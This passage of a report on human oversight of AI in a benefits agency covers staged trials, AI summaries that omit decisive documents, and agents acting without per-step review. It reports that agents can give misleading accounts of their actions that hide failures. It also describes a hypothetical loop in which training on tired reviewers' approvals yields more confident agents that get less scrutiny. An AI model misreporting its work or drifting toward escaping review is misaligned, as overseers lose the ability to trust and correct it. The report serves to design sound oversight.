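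### How an agency could test these measures

The agency could find out whether any of this works by introducing it in stages. Suppose it has 12 offices and sets a caseload limit in six of them in January and in the other six in July. In the first half of the year, it can compare how many planted errors each group catches and how many of each group's overrides are right. If it chooses the first six at random, differences between the groups are less likely to reflect better managers or easier claims.

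Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomisation, or comparisons based on introducing AI in stages, for judging whether it improves care in a hospital. The same methods are suitable for evaluating changes in oversight. Poursoltan and colleagues also warn that a successful intervention can alter the figures used to monitor a system. If the agency corrects the fault in its payroll data, overrides will fall because there is less to correct. Managers who treated this drop as a sign of inattention would be penalising caseworkers for reporting the problem.

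Twelve offices are too few to detect a small improvement, and no single trial could separate the effects of eight measures introduced together. Even a modest trial would still add to what is known. The EDPS says organisations urgently need standard measures of how well oversight works, and without them one office's results are hard to compare with another's.

### When the case arrives as a summary

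The measures so far assume that a caseworker can compare a recommendation with evidence that the system did not produce. Generative AI can prevent that comparison. Suppose a language model condenses a claimant's 40-page file to one page. The summary gives her employer and wages correctly but leaves out a letter saying that the job has ended. A caseworker who reads only the summary has no reason to object.

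Hospitals can learn from how much clinicians edit AI-drafted text and how long they spend on it. But as Poursoltan and colleagues point out, few edits may mean that the draft was accurate or that nobody looked closely. Edits are particularly poor evidence about omissions, because clinicians can only add what they know is missing.

The agency could link each statement in the summary to the page it came from, which makes false statements easier to catch but doesn't show what the model left out. To find omissions, someone has to read the whole file. If that takes 30 minutes per file, checking a random 5% of 1,000 claims takes 25 hours. The agency could also test caseworkers by planting summaries that omit a decisive document, although a caseworker can catch these only if she has time to open the file.

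### When the system has already acted

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching records and sending messages, without asking a person at each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that there may be no identifiable decision for a person to review. Agents take many small actions that matter little individually but can cause severe harm together, and checking every one would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

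Suppose an agent at the benefits agency takes 12 actions on each claim. If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 11% of claims will contain at least one mistake. At 30 seconds per action, checking 1,000 claims would take 100 hours, a third of the caseworkers' time. Many mistakes would also look harmless in isolation.

For example, the agent copies an old address from the payroll data into a claimant's record and writes to that address to ask for a missing payslip. It waits 14 days, receives no reply and closes the claim. A caseworker who checks the record finds that the letter went to the address on file, so the agent seems to have acted correctly. But the agent put that address there. To find the mistake, the caseworker would have to look at the original application or telephone the claimant.

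Mitchell and colleagues report that agents can also give misleading accounts of what they did, including ones that conceal failures. They recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. In this case, a reviewer could see from the log that the agent had changed the address, but would need evidence from outside the system to know that the new one was wrong.

They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve because an agent asks for permission so often. Twelve requests on each of 1,000 claims would likely cause it. The agency could instead let the agent gather documents freely but require a caseworker's approval before it closes a claim or stops a payment. That would reduce 12,000 requests to at most a few thousand and restore a point at which a person can refuse. The caseworker should see all the agent's changes to the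 claim together, because the wrong address and the missing reply make sense only in combination.

In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) asked 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany what they expected from AI agents. The participants hoped that agents would take over documentation, scheduling and discharge arrangements, but expected to spend some of the time they saved on checking. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. Another worried that she would never be finished, because the system would keep running after her work was done.

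The participants also expected to remain responsible for actions they had not taken. One nurse wanted to know why the system was doing something and what she could do if she disagreed. The participants were volunteers who mostly discussed systems they had not used, so the interviews are evidence of what staff fear and need, not of how much checking work agents will create. But their fears are consistent with what happened to professionals who were responsible for simpler systems and had little control over them.

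The table applies the earlier measures to summaries and agents.

| Measure | AI-written summary | Agent that has already acted |
|---|---|---|
| Protected time | Works if it includes time to open the file | Has to go to a few important actions, since nobody can check them all |
| Equal effort | Works | Works only where the agent waits for approval, because undoing an action takes more effort than leaving it |
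| Second reviewer | Helps little if both people read the same summary | Needs the log and evidence that the agent did not write |
| Recorded reasons | Must cover what was missing as well as what was wrong | Must identify the action where the case went wrong |
| Escalation | Works | Works, but must be fast enough to prevent further actions |
| Random review | Works if auditors read the whole file | Must cover whole cases, while staff can still reverse the result |
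| Planted errors | Must include omissions | Belong in a simulation, so that the agent does not act on real people |
| Pause | Works if staff can return to the files | Needs a list of unfinished actions for someone to complete or reverse |

Developers commonly train AI models on people's reactions, so reviewers' objections and approvals may also reinforce the wrong behavior in agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more confident summaries and get even less scrutiny. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something measured in a working office. An agency can reduce the risk by checking a sample of approvals against the evidence before using any of them for training.

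Because people can't follow every action an agent takes, much of the control over it has to consist of limits set in advance. Gaube and colleagues likewise expect that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems of interacting agents, which may need built-in restrictions before use. Caseworkers' objections are still useful because they show where the limits are wrong. If a caseworker discovers that the agent closed a claim after writing to an old address, the managers can forbid the agent to change addresses without the claimant's confirmation, and reopen every claim it closed after an unconfirmed change.
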